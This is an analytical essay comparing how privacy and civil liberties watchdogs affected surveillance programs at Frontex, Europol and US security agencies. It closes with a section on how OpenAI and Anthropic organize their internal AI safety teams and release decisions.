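Europol and Frontex must follow the decisions of their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whereas American inspectors general cannot issue binding decisions. The EDPS can open an investigation on its own initiative, reprimand an agency and order it to delete data. According to the EDPS website, its head is chosen jointly by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The head therefore does not owe the job to the agencies the EDPS supervises.

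Nayra Perez, Frontex's data protection officer from 2017, described the guarantees attached to her role in the agency's *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer*, written in autumn 2021. In her view, nobody in the agency may overrule or rewrite the officer's opinion. Management can decide not to follow it, but should make that decision itself, at the end of the process and with the opinion available. If operational staff negotiate a draft with the officer until everyone agrees, management receives a compromise and cannot tell which legal objections it is rejecting.

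### The plan to expand PeDRA

PeDRA (Processing of Personal Data for Risk Analysis) grew out of an agreement Frontex and Europol made in December 2015, a month after Islamist militants killed 130 people in Paris. Frontex officers asked newly arrived migrants in Italy, Greece and Spain about people suspected of smuggling, trafficking or terrorism. They sent the suspects' names, descriptions and phone numbers to Europol, which checked them against its criminal databases and stored them there. According to BIRN (2022), a network of investigative journalists, Frontex passed on data about 11,254 people between 2016 and 2021.

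Frontex's director, Fabrice Leggeri, wanted the agency to work more closely with the police, and a law that took effect in December 2019 gave it wider powers over personal data. Rules that his staff drafted in 2021 allowed border guards to record DNA, fingerprints, political and religious beliefs, and sexual orientation. The guards could also search social media profiles and collect data about victims and witnesses as well as suspects. Frontex told BIRN that it had not collected data on sexual orientation but might need it to tell whether two similar suspects were the same person.

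Niovi Vavoula, a specialist in EU privacy law, pointed out that the rules set no maximum period for keeping the data. Perez asked for more than a hundred changes. These were among her objections:

| What the draft rules allowed | Perez's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Frontex could process data about witnesses to cross-border crime | The law covered only witnesses who had information about a suspect |
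| Frontex took responsibility for data only after checking and accepting it | Nobody at the agency would answer for how its own guards collected the data |
| The officer would answer questions about data in an information system | The law required the agency to involve the officer in all data protection matters |
| Frontex could treat data as deleted once it had made the data anonymous | The draft's definition was too weak to ensure that nobody could identify the person |
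| Frontex could check possible suspects against public sources | It was "highly doubtful" that the agency had a mandate to do this |

The last objection comes from her second opinion, which Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, published with the first.

### How Frontex handled the objections

Perez was originally in charge of the rules. She wrote a first draft in 2018 and 2019, but the new law made it out of date, and by 2021 Frontex still had no rules in force. She blamed managers for not deciding which units would be responsible for the data, and a "staggering lack of resources" in her own office. Leggeri had some reason to be impatient, since the European Commission told him in July 2021 that the agency's data protection rules were "an absolute political priority".

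In April 2021 Leggeri gave the drafting to the operational units and reduced Perez's role to advising him on the result. The legal unit led the work. Its head, Caniard, also ran an office that reported directly to Leggeri, so he could control the internal review of the text. Perez did not hear about the first drafting meeting in May. She learned in June, on the day Leggeri was due to approve it, of a decision to set up a drafting board.

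From August, the Frontex data protection officer attended the drafting board's meetings and commented on its texts. That month she warned that several uses the operational units wanted, such as sending data to countries outside the EU, would clearly violate the law that governs Frontex. But she was now one participant in a group seeking consensus, an arrangement she said encroached on her legal role.

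Perez delivered her second opinion on November 16, the day before a meeting of Frontex's management board, which includes representatives of the member states and the Commission. Caniard admitted that his team had consulted her "twice with a very short notice" and said there had been no time to consider her reply. The lack of time explains why the draft did not reflect her second opinion, but she had raised many of her objections weeks earlier. Frontex gave her equally little time on a companion set of rules for other personal data, asking on October 18 for her views by October 21, according to its *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021).

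She had consulted the EDPS informally and now urged the board to consult it formally before adopting the rules. The Danish and Dutch representatives wanted to postpone the vote. The Commission's representative replied that the text was "more than mature for adoption" and, correctly, that consulting the EDPS was not legally mandatory. On December 10, Frontex sent the board members its *Invitation to make a decision by written procedure* (2021), which let them approve the rules without another meeting. The board adopted the rules on December 21.

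Perez's guarantees protected her right to object, and she objected bluntly, but they did not require the board to resolve her objections or wait for the only body that could enforce them.

### Why Frontex withdrew the rules

The EDPS first saw the rules in late January 2022, a month after the vote. In June it asked for multiple amendments. BIRN published its investigation in July, drawing on leaked minutes and on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Later that month the board urged Frontex to present amended rules as soon as possible. Statewatch reports that after the articles appeared, Frontex rescinded the old rules and began to redraft them.

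Frontex first told BIRN that Perez had played an "active, pivotal role" in the discussions. Shortly before publication, it conceded that it could have involved her more closely and said she would now redraft the rules herself, in line with the regulator's recommendations.

Frontex had put Perez back in charge before the articles came out, so the regulator's request probably had the greatest effect. The plan had also lost its main sponsor when Leggeri resigned in April, after a separate investigation into the illegal turning back of migrants at the EU's borders. Perez's opinions had little effect while she was the only one pressing them. They became useful later because they had identified the problems in detail before the regulator saw the text, and they gave journalists written proof that the agency had known.

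Frontex had earlier dropped a related plan after an outside campaign group, Privacy International, questioned whether it was legal. In 2019 the agency had offered €400,000 for a company to track people on social media, including "civil society and diaspora communities".

### Four years of unlawful transfers

Frontex's existing data transfers to Europol remained an issue after the new rules were withdrawn. Perez had warned in 2021 that Frontex might pass on data in bulk. The EDPS told BIRN that Frontex was not permitted to exchange data routinely and had to decide case by case.

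The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) visited Frontex's headquarters in October 2022 and found that staff were sending reports of their interviews with migrants directly to Europol, Eurojust (the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and national authorities without first assessing whether the transfers were necessary. It also found that the interviews were not truly voluntary and that Frontex did too little to protect interviewees' identities, according to Eurasia Review's *Frontex Illegally Processing Migrants’ Data, EU Watchdog Says*. The EDPS published these findings in May 2023 and opened an investigation.

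In December 2024 Perez emailed Frontex's new director Hans Leijtens, his deputy and the chair of the board. She wrote that the regulator had concluded that the agency "transmitted unlawfully operational personal data for 4 years to Europol". The EDPS announced a reprimand of Frontex on January 8, 2025 (EDPS, 2025). The investigative news outlet Solomon published the email that July, when Perez no longer headed the office (Solomon, 2025).

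More than two years after its visit, the regulator confirmed that the transfers were unlawful. Europol had been storing the data in the meantime. Solomon also spoke to a man named Gruber, who was trying to find out how Europol had obtained information about his organization. Gruber said he could only file another request and wait.

### The order to delete data at Europol

Europol receives much of its data from national police forces, sometimes in very large files. A copy of a suspect's phone, for example, may include messages from the suspect's dentist, relatives and customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the crime. The 2016 law that governed Europol required it to sort people into categories, such as suspects and witnesses, so that it would not keep anyone's data without a reason. Riehle (2022) explains in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* that some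 files were so large that Europol stored them without sorting the people in them.

The EDPS opened an inquiry on its own initiative in April 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol took some measures but did not do everything the EDPS had asked, so on January 3, 2022, the EDPS notified it of a binding order, which was made public a week later (EDPS, 2022). Europol had to sort new data within six months of receiving it or delete it. It had a year to deal with the files it already held, according to The Record's *EU orders Europol to delete data on citizens*.

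Europol replied that the order would harm its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge", as quoted in IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Their concern was reasonable, because investigators may discover only months later that a name in an old file belongs to an accomplice. But the same argument could justify keeping almost anything forever, and Europol had had more than a year since the admonishment to find a workable limit.

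Europol also has a data protection officer, but that officer's part in this case is much harder to trace than Perez's. An officer's advice normally stays inside the agency, and the public could read Perez's only because of leaks and information requests. The EDPS took the steps that put real pressure on Europol, from the inquiry to the order.

### The law that followed

The member states considered the stored data crucial for fighting crime. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, prepared a legal solution, according to Agence Europe. The EU then amended Europol's law, effective June 28. Articles 74a and 74b of the amended law let member states retroactively authorize Europol to process large data sets it had received before that date (eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation*).

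The deadline for the old files was still six months away. The new law allowed Europol, under certain conditions, to keep using files that it would otherwise have had to sort or delete, though the law did not formally cancel the order.

The order still had some effect. Europol had been keeping the files in breach of its own law, and to let it continue, the member states had to change that law openly and with the European Parliament's agreement. The Green group voted against the reform and later called for an urgent debate. But the people whose data was in the files gained little, since Europol could continue to hold it.

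### The regulator's case in court

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two articles. It argued that they retroactively legalized Europol's conduct and in practice annulled the EDPS's order, which undermined the EDPS's independence. A year later the court refused to hear the case. The member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law, but the EDPS must show that a law directly affects its own legal position. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023) explains that the two articles did not meet this test.

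The EDPS appealed, relying on a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice let the European Parliament sue to protect its powers although the treaty did not yet provide for it. In May 2025 an adviser to the court, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, sided with the EDPS (Riehle, *AG*). Such opinions are not binding, and the judges departed from this one on November 17, 2026. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, notes that they did not regard the EDPS as a constitutional body of the EU.

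The court reasoned that the EDPS had formally lost none of its powers. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, replies that this misses the regulator's complaint, which was that the law had made an existing order useless. His headline exaggerates in calling the regulator meaningless after the ruling, since the EDPS can still inspect Europol and issue new orders. But the ruling does mean that the EDPS cannot defend those orders in court if legislators nullify them by changing the law.

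After more than four years of litigation, no court has decided whether the 2022 law is valid, or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. Someone other than the EDPS would have to bring that case. *Case T-578/22*, an academic comment on the first ruling, had already concluded that the EDPS would have to "make the best of it" with its limited enforcement powers.

### New powers and AI tools in 2026

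Frontex and Europol have wanted to use AI on travelers' data since at least May 2022. That month, while the EDPS was still reviewing the PeDRA rules, a joint working group of the two agencies proposed using AI to profile both EU citizens and foreigners at the external borders.

On June 24, 2026, the Commission proposed a new law for Europol that would double its staff and widen its powers over data (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*). The plans would also double its budget to €3 billion and expand its use of AI to predict crime. The EDPS warned that Europol could end up keeping data on people with no link to crime indefinitely, according to Век's *Брюссель задумал резко расширить применение искусственного интеллекта в полицейском агентстве ЕС* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report. The EDPS had ordered Europol to end this practice in 2022.

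Europol can currently exchange data with private companies only to fight terrorism, extremism and online child sexual abuse. The draft law examined in Bellaert's *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (2026) would extend this to every crime Europol deals with. It would also require national police to give Europol's cross-checking service "any data that relates to" those crimes, although elsewhere it asks only for necessary information. Bellaert argues that the Commission has failed to close the existing gaps in Europol's accountability, and points out that the purpose of all this data is unclear because Europol cannot run its own investigations.

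*Bruxelas quer uma Europol armada com IA* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that data protection officials and members of the European Parliament want oversight to grow along with the powers. The EDPS now describes itself as the EU's authority for AI as well as data protection, so it has more to supervise. Officers inside the agencies may also need more staff. Perez complained of a staff shortage at Frontex, and *The Law Enforcement Directive* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2026) lists the role and resources of data protection officers among the problems found in national law enforcement.

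In EDRi's *ProtectNotSurveil coalition raises alarm about EU’s Frontex expansion plans*, campaigners say the Commission's plans would weaken Frontex's data protection rules too, to give the agency a larger role in detecting crime.

In July 2026, after an investigation by journalists, the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law (Computer Weekly, *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data*, 2026). By early November the EDPS had opened a new investigation into how Europol handles sensitive personal information, according to *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026).

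## What independence, money, access and the power to stop a program changed

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) could order Europol to delete data, but legislators still let Europol keep much of it. The American offices and the West Midlands ethics committee had no such power, yet some of them got programs changed. The table compares the main watchdogs in the seven cases.

| Program and watchdog | Appointment and removal | Access | Timing | Stop power | Outside audience | Result |
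| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA telephone records: NSA inspector general | The NSA itself appointed | Agency records, but not the legal opinions | Ten months after launch | None | Almost none | No effect on the program's scope |
| NSA telephone records: PCLOB | President appoints with Senate consent; law silent on removal | Classified files and a demonstration | Twelve years after launch | None | Congress and the public | Ended by Congress, after a leak and a court ruling |
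| National security letters: Justice Department inspector general | President appoints with Senate consent and can remove after notice | Full files in 2007, disputed from 2010 | After launch | None | Congress and the public | Changed: exigent letters ended, the wider power stayed |
| Section 702 searches: Justice Department lawyers | Staff of the Attorney General | Weekly logs and office visits | After launch | None, but a court must renew approval yearly | The surveillance court | Changed: far fewer improper searches |
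| ADVISE: Homeland Security's Privacy Office | Secretary appoints and can remove | Unaware of the live data at first | After the pilots began | None | Congress | Ended, with few users to defend it |
| Border searches of devices: Homeland Security's civil rights office (CRCL) | President appoints and can remove | Records from the agencies | After launch | None | Only with the department's clearance | Changed slightly; watchdog cut in 2025 |
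| Phone location data: Homeland Security's inspector general | President appoints with Senate consent and can remove after notice | Good in 2023, partly blocked from 2025 | After launch | None | Congress and the public | Changed for a time; watchdog's access cut |
| Violence prediction: West Midlands ethics committee | Commissioner appoints; commissioner and chief constable can jointly remove | Developers' papers and answers | Before launch | None | The public | Paused, after a coding error |
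| Frontex's data rules: data protection officer | Agency appoints; early dismissal needs the EDPS's consent | Drafts, at short notice | Before launch | None | The EDPS; the public only through leaks and information requests | Withdrawn, after the EDPS stepped in |
| Europol's stored files: EDPS | European Parliament and Council choose its head | Can inspect on its own initiative | After launch | Binding orders | The public | Disclosed; a new law undid much of the order |

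Only the EDPS could issue a binding order, so the power to stop a program cannot explain why some of the other programs changed and others did not. Early objections do not explain it either. The ethics committee and the Frontex officer both objected before launch, but a coding error had already undermined the case for the violence tool, and Frontex's board adopted its rules despite the officer's objections.

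The results depended more on whether a watchdog could take its findings to someone who controlled something the agency needed. The surveillance court could refuse to renew its approval of Section 702, and Congress could let a law expire. How much the managers wanted the program also mattered, and this is the main difference between ADVISE and the Mobile Fortify face recognition app.

### External reviewers and internal advisers

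Sinnar claims, based on case studies of CRCL, the Justice Department's inspector general and PCLOB, that external reviewers change policy more than internal advisers. She read public documents and, between 2011 and 2014, interviewed more than forty people, including twelve inspectors general, seven leaders or staff of civil liberties offices, seven public interest lawyers and two members of PCLOB. She mostly started with senior officials and asked them to suggest others, which can limit a sample to people who know one another. More than twenty people declined or did not reply. She calls the claim provisional and applies it only to changes in policy, not to whether staff obey existing rules.

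Sinnar's argument starts from the incentives of security officials. Politicians attack them after any failure to prevent terrorism, as they did when a man tried to bring down an airliner bound for Detroit in 2009. Officials often know that a program harms people's rights and have decided that it is worth the harm, so an adviser who explains the harm again will probably not change their minds. An external reviewer can change the officials' incentives by giving the facts to legislators, judges and the public. Sinnar calls this "rights by disruption", and she calls the advisers' approach of building concern for rights into policy from the start "rights by design".

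Terrorist watchlists are one of her better examples. The Justice Department's inspector general criticized how the government added people to the lists, and judges cited those criticisms when they let travelers sue. In 2014 two courts ruled that the procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List was unfair, and the government agreed to devise a new one. Because the travelers could go to court, they did not need the support of most voters, who had no stake in the matter.

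The seven cases are only partly a new test of her claim, because three involve the offices she studied. The rest support her explanation better than her categories. The Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches worked in the same department as the bureau and reported to a secret court, so they fit neither type well. They helped bring about the largest measured improvement, but it was in compliance, which her claim does not cover. The Frontex officer was an internal adviser, but her objections gained force once a regulator and the press took up the same problems. Homeland Security's inspector general is clearly an external reviewer, but ICE still refused the office's recommendation to stop using location data.

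The successful offices all had an outside audience with some power over the agency. That audience can be small. According to Sinnar, the CIA inspector general's report on interrogation influenced the agency's practices while the report was still secret from the public and most of Congress, because officials elsewhere in the executive branch could demand changes.

Publicity can also make agencies less willing to take an office's advice. After PCLOB published its findings on the telephone program, its chairman, David Medine, worried that the intelligence agencies would stop listening to the board. Sinnar suggests that this worry may have softened the board's next report, on Section 702, in 2014.

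### How an office without authority gains and loses influence

Schlanger thinks advisers can do more than Sinnar believes. *Offices of Goodness* uses its title term for offices that promote a value their agency would otherwise neglect. It examines four disputes at CRCL over laptop searches, the National Counterterrorism Center's data on Americans, information about the Occupy protests, and the Border Patrol's Spanish-language help for local police. It also draws on theory and on studies of other offices. Schlanger had headed CRCL, so she knew how the department made decisions, but she was partly judging her own work.

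In her account, such an office gains influence by making itself hard to exclude, for example by joining working groups. Its staff can also offer the agency's leaders a public endorsement in exchange for changes to a program. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2013, compares the office's power to a fire alarm, because managers who don't want it to alert outsiders will deal with its objections in advance.

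In Democracy Journal, Schlanger describes the two ways such an office can fail. It can become impotent, with managers no longer inviting its staff to meetings or ignoring what they say there. It can also be captured by colleagues. The more decisions the staff take part in, the more pressure they feel to go along with whatever the agency wants, and a normal wish to get on with coworkers adds to that pressure.

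The NSA's civil liberties office was exposed to both dangers when Schlanger wrote. It had a director and six other posts, and the director had hired five people from inside the agency, largely because outsiders faced long delays for security clearances. Secrecy also weakened the office's bargaining position, because it could not publicly endorse a program the public did not know about. Schlanger suggested requiring the NSA to tell the office each year what every surveillance power affecting Americans had contributed to intelligence. The office could then have weighed benefits against drawbacks without waiting for a leak, whereas PCLOB had to wait for one.

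She also wanted more jobs, inside and outside government, for people with a record of defending civil liberties. Staff whose only prospects are inside the agency have a reason to please it, and the hope of one of these jobs would give them a reason to stay committed to civil liberties.

Sinnar objects that none of this explains how an office gets leverage when leaders are set on a program. An adviser depends on those leaders' trust and may earn it by defending the agency in public. Schlanger herself wrote to The New York Times in 2011 to criticize an editorial about immigration detention, and the civil liberties officer for the Director of National Intelligence published articles defending the agencies after Snowden's leak. Sinnar also describes "mission drift" at CRCL, where some civil rights outreach became work for the department's counterterrorism goals.

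Vermeule's review helps settle the disagreement. He argues that agencies often slight a value because nobody thinks of it, and that an office like CRCL can correct such neglect even if it cannot stop deliberate abuse. The cases fit this fairly well. ADVISE's managers did not know about the privacy rules, and many FBI employees searched Section 702 messages without realizing it. Pointing out the problem did much to correct it. But Frontex's board and the White House officials who approved the counterterrorism center's rules had heard the objections and went ahead.

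In *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, written after the department announced the 2025 dismissals, Schlanger concedes that internal watchdog offices cannot stop "determined and high-level decisions to subvert the law". Her example is the transfer of Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, which CRCL could not have ended even with its full staff. The dismissals were a harsher outcome for CRCL than being ignored or captured.

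### Independence and the dismissals of inspectors general

Inspectors general have more formal independence than advisers, but it did not protect them in January 2025. In *Undoing Accountability*, a highly critical report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general on January 24 and at least four more by March 2026. The January dismissal emails were identical and gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one inspector general, in both cases for an alleged fault.

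Some later removals closely followed criticism of the administration. Trump dismissed Paul Martin, inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened checks on humanitarian aid. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress in May 2025 that the department was withholding records from her office, and Trump removed her twelve days later. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

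Eight of the people dismissed in January sued. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes, who also heard the challenge to Homeland Security's cuts, found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, because he had given Congress neither notice nor reasons. But she refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025) reports that she had questioned at a March hearing whether reinstatement would make practical sense. According to Pasternak, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank in October, again without proper notice or a reason.

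The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the suit as ongoing. Even if the inspectors general win, the President may remove them after giving proper notice. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President must be able to remove his "subordinates". But *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district court then upheld protections for some lower-ranking officers.

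By October 2025 more than three quarters of the inspector general posts that the President fills were vacant. Of Trump's first eight appointees, six had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations, according to a Government Executive count that Pasternak cites. Christopher Fox became inspector general for the intelligence agencies that month after serving as a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office he then had to oversee. His earlier job gives readers a reason to doubt any favorable report he issues, though he may be a fair auditor.

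Earlier presidents had weakened watchdogs more quietly by leaving posts empty, as Bush and Obama did at PCLOB. The board was down to one voting member in March 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), and was again in 2025.

Independence affected what the watchdogs wrote more than how the agencies acted. Bush administration officials heavily edited PCLOB's first report, and one member resigned in response. Congress made the board an independent agency in 2007, which later let it publish its finding that the telephone program was unlawful. Also in 2007, Congress let Homeland Security's Privacy Office send it reports without edits by the department or the White House, though the Justice Department's lawyers objected that this was unconstitutional.

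CRCL had much less freedom, particularly on legal questions. Former staff told Sinnar that the office almost never asked the Secretary to adopt its reading of the law over the department general counsel's. Six of the general counsel's lawyers spent much or most of their time on CRCL's work, and three of them worked in its offices.

But an independent watchdog may still lose, as the Frontex officer did even though she was protected from dismissal. At Homeland Security, Joseph Cuffari remained inspector general throughout 2025 while the department cut off his staff's access to databases.

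### Staff and money

The best figures are for Homeland Security. The table takes the department's workforce as 240,000 in every year, which is only roughly right.

| Office | Year | Staff | Department employees per member of the office's staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRCL | 2014 | 104 | 2,300 |
| CRCL | January 2025 | 147 | 1,600 |
| CRCL | March 2026 | about 40 | 6,000 |
| Inspector general | 2024 | 795 | 300 |
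| Inspector general | 2026 | 700 | 340 |

In 2014 CRCL's budget was a little over $20 million, roughly one dollar in every 3,000 of the department's budget of about $60 billion. Congress often gave the office more than the department had requested, according to Schlanger, which suggests that the department valued it less than Congress did.

The watchdogs have since shrunk while the programs they check have grown. Lee (2026) notes that before the 2024 election Congress was already spending more on immigration enforcement than on all other federal law enforcement combined, and that Trump then moved more money to Homeland Security. The Justice Department inspector general's staff fell from 574 in 2024 to 500 in 2026.

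Similar ratios cannot be calculated for the NSA because the agency does not publish the size of its workforce. In 2014, its civil liberties office had seven people, who worked alongside hundreds of compliance staff. PCLOB, which covers a subject involving most of the government's security agencies, had two permanent staff at the start of that year.

A shortage of staff helps explain what watchdogs overlooked, including ADVISE. But the size of an office is a poor guide to whether anyone followed its advice. PCLOB had very few staff when it produced its most influential report, while an inspector general's office with 700 people could not log in to a database of border crossings.

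### Access and stop power

Access mattered most for what the watchdogs could discover. Reviewers who could not watch the software work missed the NSA's alert list and the FBI's "participants" filter for years. But good access alone did not bring change. PCLOB and the Frontex officer both saw what they needed to, and the agencies still did not act on their advice at first.

The closest American example of officials using a power to stop a program came in 2004, when Justice Department lawyers refused to certify the NSA's bulk collection of internet records. In Democracy Journal, Schlanger calls the effect on civil liberties little more than symbolic, because the surveillance court approved the same collection four months later at the lawyers' urging. Judges did gain a supervisory role over the collection.

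The EDPS's order to Europol had a similar outcome, so blocking a program can lead its supporters to seek firmer authority for it instead of giving it up. Europol's supporters at least had to do this in an open vote, where opponents could argue against them, whereas the NSA's lawyers went to a secret court without the public's knowledge.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table's ten rows are too few for statistics, and all of these programs became well known because someone published documents about them. Sinnar does not claim that her three offices are typical, and says that few inspectors general took as strong an interest in rights as the one at the Justice Department. CRCL, the Frontex officer and Homeland Security's inspector general all suffered clear defeats, so the selection did not simply favor success. Comparisons within one agency are safer than comparisons between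 agencies. For example, the FBI's rate of improper searches fell after the bureau changed its software, while its basic mission stayed the same.

The table probably leaves out many quiet successes by advisers. As Sinnar points out, their memos may stay secret even after a Freedom of Information Act request, and their influence may consist of small comments made over months. An adviser who prevents a mistake can't easily take credit without embarrassing the agency. Schlanger credits CRCL with a key role in better policies on sexual abuse in immigration detention and on language barriers, neither of which appears in a list of surveillance disputes.

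But failures can stay hidden in the same way, as the lost argument over the counterterrorism center's data nearly did. Nobody can say whether the hidden successes outnumber the hidden failures, so Sinnar is right to call her claim provisional.

Leaks, courts and elections explain much of what happened. Without Snowden, PCLOB would have studied a different law first, and CRCL lost most of its staff within ten weeks of a change of President. But these forces don't easily explain the end of the FBI's exigent letters, which the bureau banned after the inspector general exposed them, without a leak or court ruling compelling it to. Sinnar partly credits that office's work to Glenn Fine, who led it for most of the decade after September 11 and regularly investigated abuses of rights. An office with the same powers but a less interested leader might have found nothing.

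### Whether watchdogs make intrusive programs easier to adopt

A more troubling objection is that watchdogs help intrusive laws pass. In her earlier study of inspectors general, Sinnar collected statements by members of Congress that audit requirements had helped pass the 2006 renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2008 act that created Section 702. If either law would have failed without its audit requirement, the promise of oversight did more harm to privacy than the audits could have prevented.

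Independent offices may be especially useful for this purpose. Sinnar cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argue that a President may accept independent oversight to gain credibility and, through it, more power. She also cites Trevor Morrison's argument, made about the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, that an office's approval can make a decision look legitimate only if the office is able to refuse. An overseer that has approved a program may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

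Nobody knows how Congress would have voted without the audit clauses. The 2006 clause led to the review that exposed the exigent letters, so the votes it won for the FBI's supporters came with some scrutiny of the bureau. But the FBI kept its broad power to demand records without a judge's approval, and better paperwork made that power easier to defend. On this evidence, the audits reduced abuse of the law, but the critics are right that its reach stayed almost unchanged.

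The danger is greater when an office keeps its name after losing its independence. PCLOB released a staff report in April 2026, when the board had only one member left and Congress would soon have to vote on Section 702. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, welcomed the timing and said the conclusions "make a strong case for reauthorizing the provision". Senator Ron Wyden told Nextgov, "No one should fall for it." Congress let Section 702 lapse ten weeks later despite the report's endorsement.

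## How AI developers organize their internal safety teams

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety teams to test the models for dangers and recommend safeguards. An executive usually decides whether to release a model, so the teams resemble internal advisers such as Homeland Security's civil rights office. The teams have an advantage over that office because they can normally test a model themselves before its release.

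OpenAI has added a committee of directors, and Anthropic an outside trust, meant to check their executives. Most of these arrangements depend on policies that the companies wrote and can change, though California and EU law now require some of them.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years.

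Safety researchers need computing power to train models and run experiments, and they compete for it with the teams that build products. OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Because the company kept acquiring more, that amount would become a smaller share of the total. OpenAI also published no schedule for providing the computing power and gave outsiders no way to check whether the team received it.

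The team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received the promised share of compute and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The two accounts agree, though Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders and Fortune's sources were unnamed.

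Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about thirty to about sixteen. In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left and said he wanted to publish more freely. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people.

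These changes don't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, because it moved many of the staff to other teams. But the head of a separate team can complain about its budget, as Leike did, and that is harder for researchers scattered across the company.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, then decides and may accept the remaining risk.

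The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the company's executives. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

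The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. A nonprofit controls the company, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. In return, it agreed that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and could order safety measures up to halting a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules would allow. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

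None of the American watchdogs in the seven cases had a power like this to stop a program. The undertakings also gave two outside officials a reason to intervene if OpenAI weakened the committee. But the committee learns about the models largely from the executives it oversees, just as the West Midlands ethics committee learned about the violence tool from the people who developed it. Outsiders also can't tell how OpenAI's committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release.

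### Anthropic's scaling officer and trust

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy lists dangerous abilities that models might acquire and the safeguards each would require, and a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees it. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. The officer also had to make sure the safety work received enough resources, and staff could report violations of the policy anonymously.

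Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder in October 2024. Someone that senior is harder to ignore than Homeland Security's advisers were. But Kaplan also helps lead the research that produces the models, so he has to judge work he is partly responsible for. The FBI's compliance office had the same weakness when it let managers rank the legal risks in their own programs.

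The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from Anthropic's daily business. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and under the company's 2023 design they choose some of the directors and eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026). It also promised the trustees regular briefings.

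Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise in earlier versions of its policy, which was to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, even if that meant stopping work on a model. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally", but commits it to staying in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

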